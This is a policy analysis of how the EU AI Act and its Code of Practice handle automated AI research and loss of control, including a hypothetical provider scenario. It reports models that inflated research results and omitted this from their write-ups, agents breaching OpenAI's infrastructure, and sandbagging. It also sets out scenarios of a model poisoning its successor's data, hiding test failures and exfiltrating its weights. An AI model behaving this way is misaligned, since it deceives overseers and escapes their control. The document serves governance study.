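# Automated AI research as a systemic risk in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

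## What the AI Act regulates and why automated AI research raises concern

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Much of it covers AI systems with a particular use, such as sorting job applications. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Companies that provide the most capable of these models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code) sets out one way to do so. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies.

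Automated AI research is the use of AI models to do the research and engineering by which companies build and improve AI models. It includes writing training code, running experiments and, in more advanced forms, deciding which experiments to run. In its most extreme form, recursive self-improvement, a model designs and trains its own successor without people. No article of the AI Act mentions automated AI research by name. Whether EU law treats it as a risk, and what companies must do about it, depends on how broadly the Act's general definition of systemic risk applies, on a few words in the preamble, and on the Code of Practice, which addresses automated research as a possible cause of humans losing control of a model.

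### The reasons for concern

Testing a new model for dangerous behaviour takes people and time. If models do most of the research, a company could produce new generations of models faster than anyone can test them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own researchers use AI, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Alignment is the work of making models follow human intentions. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems advance beyond people's ability to control them.

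The case against this is that when one step of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining step sets the pace, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as its model Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the constraint. Automation may also speed up safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and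 written the scoring rules, which is a serious limit because nobody has a comparable score for whether a new model is safe to release.

Flaws may also pass from one model to the next. A model that helps build its successor may write the successor's training data, its training code and the tests the company uses to evaluate it. A defect in the older model, such as a habit of passing tests without doing the task, can enter the newer one through any of these. Anthropic describes how today's rare cases of misalignment might compound over generations, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". It also describes another possibility, in which well-aligned models find safety methods that people have missed. The company adds that building tools to tell which of the two is happening may prove impossible.

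Both problems get worse if people see less of the work. Anthropic now has a version of Claude review proposed code changes before they enter the codebase. When the company looked back at the bugs that had caused earlier claude.ai incidents, it found that this reviewer would have flagged about one in three. That is a real gain, but a reviewer from the same model family may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. At OpenAI, agents compromised the company's research infrastructure, and on 20 July 2026 the company temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. People noticed and intervened, so the episode is evidence both that oversight still worked and that it is under strain.

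The companies do not currently think catastrophe is likely. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. It previously rated the risk "very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### How far the automation has gone

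In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also tested its models' judgement at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. The models proposed a next step, and another instance of Claude compared their proposals with the researcher's choice. The best model beat the researcher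 64% of the time. At other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Most of these figures count code or running time, which both companies concede is a loose guide to research progress.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, set the harder test of carrying a research project from idea to result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's gains, after adjusting for its slower training and excluding gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's achieved none. Both models had rerun near-identical training until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up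 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that trusted those write-ups would have adopted a technique of little or no value.

Newer models did no better at meeting a professional standard. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models given tasks from Epoch's own work met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. In the previous round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, and then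 treated those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

The laboratories' figures and Epoch's are compatible, because models now do much of the execution while people still supply most of the judgement. But the concerns apply even without full automation, because they grow with the amount of work that nobody checks.

### Systemic risk in the Act

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning through the products and services that other companies build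 on the model.

Automated AI research clearly involves advanced capabilities. It fits the harm condition in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk less well, because research harms no one by itself; the harm would come from what the resulting models did. A flaw passed from model to model and into the products built on them would spread across the value chain, as the definition describes. The definition therefore fits loss of control better than the research that might lead to it.

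Article 51 determines which models fall under these rules. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under recital 112, the provider should notify the AI Office within two weeks after the model meets this threshold or it becomes known that it will. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, they may have to give notice before training ends. The Commission can also designate a model based on other criteria, which under recital 111 include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to.

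Training compute is a poor proxy for whether a model can do research, because it measures only how much computation went into the model. If automated research makes training more efficient, later models may reach the same capabilities with less computation. Article 51 allows the Commission to amend the compute threshold in response to such improvements.

Article 55(1) places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk:

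- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate risks matters most for automated research. It covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" or "use" as well as from its placing on the market, the Act's term for first making it available in the EU. A company that has its current model write training code for the next one is using one model and developing another, so the wording covers that work even though no customer is involved. But the duty falls on providers, and a company becomes a provider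 by placing a model on the market, so it is unclear whether the duty covers models that are never released outside the company.

The Act comes closest to naming automated AI research in recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede its articles. *Recital 110*, as published by the European Commission, lists risks to which international approaches have drawn attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the danger of AI models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Training another model is only part of AI research, and a model can do it routinely, so the phrase gives only limited support for treating automated AI research as a risk under the Act.

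Recitals guide the interpretation of the Act's articles, but the EU's Court of Justice has long held that they have no binding force. The AI Office can cite recital 110 to support reading Article 3(65) as covering loss of control, but it cannot fine a company for breaching the recital. The office is still following the automation of AI research, which it included in a stocktaking of technological developments presented to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

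The EU has amended the Act since the Code appeared. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postpones many duties for high-risk AI systems, adds prohibited practices and expands the AI Office's enforcement role. The summary in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists no changes to the systemic-risk duties, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, describes the changes as mainly affecting deadlines and supervisory powers. The definition, the compute threshold and the four duties therefore appear unchanged.

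### The status of the Code and its signatories

The articles require providers to mitigate systemic risks without specifying how, so the Code provides that detail. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reproduces with the Safety and Security chapter.

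Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that refuses can comply in another way. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate means of demonstrating compliance. The Commission also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty on its page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, the Code's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory that followed every measure fell short of Article 55.

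The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. This number overstates the reach of the safety chapter, because companies with no systemic-risk model may also sign. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*) and was still not on the list in September 2026. If a Meta model meets the Act's conditions, Meta has the same four duties under Article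 55 and must satisfy the AI Office without relying on the Code.

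## How automated AI research moved from a separate risk to a cause of loss of control

The Code went through three public drafts before the final text of July 2025. The drafters took comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, civil society groups and governments. Each draft had a list of systemic risks that every signatory with a sufficiently capable model would have to assess. Automated AI research had its own entry in the first list, but in the final list it appears only as a possible cause of loss of control.

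### The four versions

The Commission released the first draft on 14 November 2024 with *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The draft listed six risks, including "Automated use of models for AI Research and Development". The drafters feared this "could greatly increase the pace of AI development" and make the development of the most capable models unpredictable. The draft listed loss of control separately, as the inability to control powerful autonomous models. It therefore treated very fast progress as a risk in its own right, even if every model stayed under control.

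Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) merged the two entries into one called "loss of human oversight". The new entry covered the inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous AI. Its examples included models that evade oversight or tend to deceive, and research capabilities that "could greatly accelerate AI research and development". The draft kept the concern about unpredictable development almost word for word, but made it part of the oversight risk. It also added automated AI research to the capabilities that companies had to consider when analysing any systemic risk. The first draft's list had mentioned a model's ability to train other models, but not AI research as a whole.

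The third draft followed on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The draft cut the compulsory list to four risks and restored the name "loss of control". METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used the same four risks in a sample safety framework based mainly on this draft.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control in Appendix 1.4 as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to the appendix, this risk may emerge from misalignment, deception, self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", among other things. Appendix 1.3.1 separately lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a potential source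 of systemic risk.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Place of automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | A risk of its own |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | An example within loss of human oversight, and a capability to consider |
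| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | No entry of its own |
| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | A possible cause of loss of control, and a source of systemic risk |

The two mentions in the final text differ in scope. The definition of loss of control refers to models that create or improve other models "autonomously". OpenAI could argue that this phrase does not describe its automated research intern, which works under human direction. The entry in Appendix 1.3.1 covers the capability to automate research whether or not a person is supervising, and companies must take it into account when they identify risks under the Code.

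### Why the drafters moved it

The drafters did not explain in the second draft why they no longer listed automated AI research as a separate risk. In a note on their changes to the list, they wrote more generally that capabilities are "not risks in themselves" but that companies should consider them in risk analysis. They added that many of the listed capabilities have beneficial uses, and that a model with one of them does not necessarily pose a systemic risk. This is true of AI research, which can also serve safety.

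But the principle only partly explains the change. The first draft listed the automated use of models for research, which is something a company does. The drafters reworded it as a capability only in the second draft. Article 55 of the Act covers risks that stem from the use of a model, so the drafters could have kept the activity on the list without calling any capability a risk. A better argument for the merger is that loss of control is one step closer to the harm than the research that might lead to it.

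The second draft also showed how the drafters had selected the risks. They started from the Act's definition of systemic risk. They then asked whether the harm could arrive quickly, set off further harms, be hard to reverse, or follow from the actions of a few people. They also applied three practical tests:

- **International recognition:** major international frameworks, such as the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, recognise the risk sufficiently.
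- **Assessable by providers:** methods for assessing the risk exist or could reasonably be developed, and the company that provides the model can meaningfully apply them.
- **Established practice:** existing work by companies, scientists or others has shown that people can assess at least some aspects of the risk.

A good case could be made today that automated AI research meets the practical tests. Recital 110 already mentions a closely related risk, models training other models, and OpenAI and Epoch AI have both measured parts of AI research automation. However, nobody can yet measure how much danger a given amount of automation adds, and loss of control has a similar measurement problem.

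The drafters were unsure whether the list belonged in the Code. Systemic risk is a legal concept that must mean the same for signatories and non-signatories, so they suggested that parts of the list might belong in AI Office guidelines instead. The list stayed in the Code, but the criteria for identifying systemic risks changed. Appendix 1.2 of the final text keeps the conditions from the Act and the criteria on speed, chain reactions and reversibility. It drops the criteria on whether providers can assess a risk and whether anyone has done so before. A signatory therefore cannot exclude a new systemic risk under these criteria merely because good tests for it do not exist yet.

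### What happened to the concern about speed

Signatories still have to consider automated research now that it comes under loss of control. Measure 2.1 of the final text requires every signatory to treat the four risks in Appendix 1.4, including loss of control, as systemic risks of its model, regardless of what its own risk identification finds. It must then develop and analyse loss-of-control scenarios. A company whose models do much of its research would find it hard to justify leaving automated research out of them.

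The final text does not name the pace of progress itself as a risk. Suppose a company's models follow every instruction and staff can shut them down at any time. The models make research five times faster, and the company produces new generations before outside testers, regulators or its own safety staff have understood the last one. The first draft's entry on automated research and the second draft's example both describe this situation well. Under the final definition, it would not yet count as loss of control, because people can still direct, modify and shut down each model.

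"High velocity" is one of two phrases in Appendix 1 that might seem to fill the gap, but it cannot put the pace of research on a signatory's list of systemic risks as a separate item. The appendix lists it among the contributing characteristics of systemic risks, and it applies to a risk that "can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations". The phrase describes how quickly harm arrives once a risk exists, which is different from how quickly a company improves its models. Two years of accelerated research could lead to a harm that builds up slowly. Velocity also only helps to characterise a risk that the signatory has already listed. For example, it can make loss of control look more serious if successive models arrive too fast to test.

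The other phrase is "concentration of power", one of the examples in Appendix 1.1 that signatories must draw on when they list possible risks. The second draft had not included it among the additional risks. The phrase is closer to the original concern, because a company that automates its research well before others could gain a lead that neither competitors nor governments can match. But it covers only the case where one party pulls ahead. If five companies speed up together, safety testing falls behind at all five even though none gains power over the others. The obligation is also weaker than for loss of control, because a signatory must consider concentration of power but may then conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

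Measure 1.3 is less prominent but may matter more than either phrase. It requires a signatory to reassess its Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risks, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework will no longer be adequate. Such grounds include a material change in how the company develops models, if the change could foreseeably make the risks from at least one model unacceptable. Handing most research to AI agents could be such a change. The Code's precautionary principle also calls on signatories to extrapolate "research and development trajectories" when they identify risks. These provisions allow the AI Office to ask about speed, but they leave the first judgement to the company, which has commercial reasons to move quickly.

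### Whether loss of control belongs on the compulsory list

The Code now includes automated research only as a cause of loss of control, so a challenge to that entry also challenges the duty to assess automated research. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models and datasets, made such a challenge in *EU AI Act* (2025), two days after the third draft appeared. It called loss of control, as the draft defined it, "closer to a science-fiction scenario than to a hazard" with any plausibility. It asked the drafters to move loss of control, harmful manipulation and CBRN risks to the optional list, at least until the Code's next review in two years. Of the four compulsory risks, it accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough to measure and mitigate.

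Hugging Face also argued that without a scientific consensus on how to assess loss of control, no company can prove that it has taken proper care. Large companies that share little about their methods can still produce test results that look relevant, it said, but small and open developers cannot, because they depend on shared and well-founded methods. Hugging Face had raised a related concern about the first draft, warning that speculative categories would take resources from risks with better evidence.

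The chairs had answered some of this in an FAQ published with the third draft. They expected the rules for systemic risk to apply to only 5 to 15 companies and intended a lighter process for newcomers with fewer resources. Hugging Face replied that small teams increasingly build models that match the best, and that the draft mostly scaled its requirements to the risk rather than to the developer's size. The chairs had also cited research to support their concern about loss of control. Hugging Face considered it of marginal value because most of it came from companies that profit when people think their models are powerful and that disclosed little about the systems they had tested.

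The drafters kept loss of control on the compulsory list. The final text directly addresses the demand for consensus through its precautionary principle, which applies "particularly" to risks for which scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. Lawmakers elsewhere have since taken a similar view. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that California's Senate Bill 53 and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also address loss of control. Legislators' concern matters for the drafters' first practical test, but it may be mistaken.

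Events in 2026 are better evidence. In July, agents compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and an OpenAI agent reportedly hacked Hugging Face, within 16 months of that company calling the risk science fiction. If an agent breaks into a company on its operator's instructions, that is cyber offence. Doing so against its operator's wishes is closer to loss of control, but it fully meets the Code's definition only if people can no longer reliably direct the agent or shut it down.

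The plausibility argument is therefore much less convincing now. The incident at OpenAI was not a catastrophe, but the agents did damage inside systems the company uses to build AI. If the drafters had accepted the request, assessing this risk would still be optional. The argument about proof remains more convincing. Researchers can measure whether a model deceives its testers or completes a research project, but they cannot use such results to reliably estimate the probability that people will lose control. Large companies can afford to run many of these imperfect tests but small ones cannot, so making the assessment compulsory still puts small companies at a disadvantage.

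### The objection from fundamental rights

Civil society groups, by contrast, objected that the third draft left too many risks off the compulsory list. The first two drafts had included large-scale discrimination, but the third moved it to an optional appendix with other risks to fundamental rights. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that assessing such risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

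The disagreement was about the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The drafters read this as requiring a causal link, so that a risk counts only if it comes from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. Loss of control easily meets that test, and automated research would too. Discrimination is harder to justify including, because much simpler models also discriminate. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that a model's reach should count as well, since a widely used model spreads an old harm much further. It also cited research which found that larger models can become more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they understand the dialect better. If that result holds generally, some discrimination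 grows with capability and would meet even the drafters' narrower test.

The drafters said they made the change because these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT reviewed those laws and found gaps in each. The Act's rules for AI systems may not apply when a company builds a general-purpose model into a product that is not classed as high-risk. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

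The chairs also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used, according to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter whose signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19. The signatories objected that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights in any meaningful way. Their criticism is fair, because if company practice helps to decide which risks are compulsory, companies' priorities shape the law that is meant to constrain them. The same method helped put loss of control on the compulsory list, but the signatories did not ask the drafters to remove it, so their objection is compatible with keeping the duty to assess automated research.

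Appendix 1.1 of the final text makes fundamental rights one of five types of risk that every signatory must consider, with examples including discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. But none of these became one of the four specified risks, and a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. After considering such risks, a signatory may conclude that its model poses none. Discrimination and the sheer pace of AI research, which each had its own entry in the first draft, therefore have much the same status in the final text.

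### Reports during development and near misses

Industry lobbied mostly against the reporting duties. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve associations from Europe's digital sector found these duties too cumbersome in the third draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, set out the objections in detail. It also asked the drafters to make harmful manipulation optional, arguing that this risk depends on how companies build a model into a product, but did not ask the same for loss of control.

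Two of its other requests matter more for automated research. The first concerned Measure II.9.2 of the third draft, which would have given a company only four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model to send the AI Office forecasts of the model's capabilities, its potential systemic risks and plans to deal with them. The submission argued that training would usually still be under way at that point, so the report would be premature and misleading. It wanted companies to rely instead on their general Frameworks and on the report they give the AI Office when they release a model.

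An early report would be useful even if its forecast of a model's abilities were uncertain. The concern about accuracy is reasonable, because those abilities can change a great deal in the last stages of training. But a company can use a new model for its own research before it sells access to anyone, and by the time of release, the model may have spent months writing code for its successor. The forecast would at least help the AI Office decide where to ask questions during that period.

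The final text sets a similar deadline for the Framework, which a signatory must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days. For risks with defined tiers of severity, the Framework must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The office can therefore see a forecast before release. However, the Framework describes how a company manages risk across its models, whereas Measure II.9.2 required information about the particular model in training. The final text also keeps the principle, found in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), that companies start assessing risks during development. They must run lighter evaluations at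 set points throughout a model's life, for example after a certain amount of training.

The submission also asked for reporting to be mandatory only for confirmed serious incidents. It argued that the Act mentions only serious incidents and that "near misses" had no clear boundary. The final text defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories must take information about near misses into account when they identify risks. A near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable is also a ground for reassessing the Framework. The drafters justify tracking information early on the grounds that the evidence leading up to an incident is often scattered, and that a company may lose or overwrite it before anyone realises what happened.

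Most of the evidence about loss of control is likely to come from near misses, in which an agent evades oversight for a while but someone stops it in time. A complete loss of control might leave nobody able to report it.

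## What the Code requires when a model can do AI research

The Code has no special procedure for models that do AI research, so each signatory has to work out how such a model could lead to loss of control and then follow the general procedure in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. As a hypothetical example, a company called Halden has signed the Code and is about to release a model, H4, in the EU. H4 already writes most of Halden's training code, runs experiments and drafts the summaries that researchers read. People choose the research questions and approve large training runs. Halden will also use H4 to build its successor, H5.

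### Scenarios and tests

Under Measure 2.2, Halden must develop scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified. It writes three for loss of control. In one, H4 introduces a flaw into H5's training data and nobody notices until customers are using H5. In another, H4 grades H5's safety tests and hides a failure. In the third, H4 copies its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to a computer outside Halden's control. Halden must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

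Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art tests of what H4 can do and tends to do, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Appendix 3 adds quality standards. The results must be reproducible and must hold outside the test environment. Testers must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. They also need adequate access, which may include H4's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards.

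For a model that does research, the most important of these standards is that test conditions, including the tools the model can use, must match expected use. H4 may look harmless in a chat window but behave differently when it has write access to the training code.

Appendix 3 gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. If H4 helps Halden improve H4 every two weeks, Halden will have replaced the tested version before a four-week test ends. Halden may reuse earlier results that still apply. It also chooses when to run the lighter tests required throughout H4's life, and could schedule one for the day H4 first gets write access to H5's training code.

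Independent outside evaluators must also test H4. The only exemptions are if H4 is at least as safe as a model Halden has already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. In the second case, Halden must treat the missing outside test as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Outside testing of research ability has been rare. According to the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only category tracked in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator. Apollo Research did test that model for sandbagging, which is also relevant to loss of control.

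Appendix 3 does not limit how much of the testing H4 may do. If H4 writes the test code and summarises the results, it produces part of the evidence about itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is stricter in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers consider that "much of the key evidence is suspect" once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment. The Code's general demand for rigour also supports this check, but a company could comply with the wording of Appendix 3 without making it.

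### Deciding whether to proceed

Halden must next define risk tiers for loss of control. Measure 4.1 allows other criteria for some risks, but not for the four specified risks, which include loss of control. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and H4 must not have reached at least one of them yet. Suppose Halden puts H4 in tier 1 because it completes day-long research tasks under supervision. A model reaches tier 2 when it completes half of a set of week-long projects with people checking only the result. It reaches tier 3 when it can produce a better successor without human help.

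Halden must also apply a safety margin that allows for later improvements, errors in past assessments and safeguards the model might get around. If H4 completes 45% of the week-long projects, Halden would find it hard to defend treating H4 as safely below tier 2.

Measure 4.2 then allows Halden to continue developing, selling or using H4 only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, so the rule covers Halden's use of H4 to work on H5. If Halden finds the risks unacceptable, or expects to soon, it must act before continuing. It could take away H4's access to H5's safety tests, require a person to approve every change to the training code, or hold back the release. It must then assess the risks again.

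Halden's Framework includes a forecast of when Halden will pass its next tier. Halden may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. If H4 speeds up research, a forecast based on last year's trend will put the date too late. Halden therefore has to estimate the acceleration to make a credible forecast, even though the Code does not list acceleration as a risk. The AI Office can later compare the forecast with what happened.

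### What Halden must report

The Model Report must describe how Halden uses H4, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (Measure 7.1). Halden therefore has to disclose that H4 writes H5's training code and, if H4 also grades H5's tests, to disclose that too. No other reporting duty in the Code covers automated research so directly. However, Measure 7.1 does not require figures, such as the share of code that people still review.

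Measure 7.3 requires Halden to describe, at a high level, how it plans to develop H4 further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. Halden must also describe how its more advanced models may differ from its current ones. Halden could meet this requirement with a few general sentences, although it would have trouble leaving out H5.

Measure 7.5 covers any development work that materially changes the wider risk picture. Its examples include a much more efficient model design and written reasoning that people find harder to follow. If H4 discovered a training method that halved the necessary compute, Halden would probably have to report it. None of the examples concerns the pace of research, but a doubling of that pace could also qualify if it materially changed the risks.

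Halden must also name the conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. One might be that people stop reviewing changes to H5's safety tests. If that happened, Measure 7.6 would require an updated Model Report. New tools, a change in how Halden uses H4 or a near miss could also require one. Even without such an event, Halden must update the report every six months while H4 is among its most capable models on the market, with three exceptions:

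- H4's capabilities, tendencies, and access to tools and resources have not changed since the last report.
- Halden will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- H4 counts as similarly safe or safer than an already assessed model for every identified risk.

If the AI Office believes Halden is acting in good faith, Halden may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it must send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk picture. The interim report does not have to cover H4's role in building H5, so the AI Office might not learn of it until three weeks after the release.

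### The model as an insider

The Code's security rules treat the model itself as a possible threat. The glossary defines "insider threats" to include hostile operations by AI models with access to sensitive resources, as well as by disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Appendix 4.4 lists sandboxes (isolated computing environments) as protection against a model copying itself to outside systems. It also lists checking the training data for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk of sabotage.

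These measures are harder to apply to a model that does research. H4 needs access to code, data and computing power to do its work, so Halden cannot isolate it completely. Checking the training data would miss a harmful change to the training code. Halden must protect against insider sabotage in general, but it would have to work out for itself how to review H4's code.

If H4 exfiltrates its own weights, Halden must report this to the AI Office within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that H4 was involved (Measure 9.3). The definition of exfiltration covers access to the weights in secure storage as well as their transfer, so Halden could not wait to find out whether a copy had been transferred. The first report must include the known chain of events, but the analysis of causes can follow later. The deadline is less clear for sabotage that leaves the weights in place, because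 Halden would first have to decide whether a covert change to H5's training data, for example, was a serious incident.

### No compulsory tier for AI research

Halden chose tiers that measure research, although the Code did not require this. The Code requires tiers for loss of control, and automated AI research is only a possible source of that risk. A rival with an identical model could base its tiers on deception and self-copying alone. Its model could then go from writing snippets of code to running whole research projects without reaching a new tier. The rival would still have to consider research ability when identifying risks, but its Framework would not tie that ability to a particular safeguard.

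OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code, shows how tiers can work in practice. To reach its second tier for loss of control, a model must have an impact "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks" and be able to reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A model that could do a researcher's job but not hide what it was doing would meet only the first condition.

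Whether a model has reached a tier is partly a "holistic judgment", which is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable. The public version does not give the tier of OpenAI's current models or a forecast of when they will reach the next one. The Code allows companies to remove sensitive material from public summaries, so the AI Office may have both.

OpenAI's wording on updates is also looser than the Code's. OpenAI considers a six-monthly update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially changed", whereas the Code's exception also requires that its tendencies and access to tools have not changed. If the same model were given wider access to research infrastructure, the Code's exception would no longer apply, but OpenAI's wording would lead to an update only if the company judged that the change undermined its case that the risk is acceptable.

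### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have thresholds for automated AI research in their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 also has two, while Anthropic has one threshold that a model can meet in either of two ways.

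| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Safeguards during development, whatever the release plans |
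| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research | Better security, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | A reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
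| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | A reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

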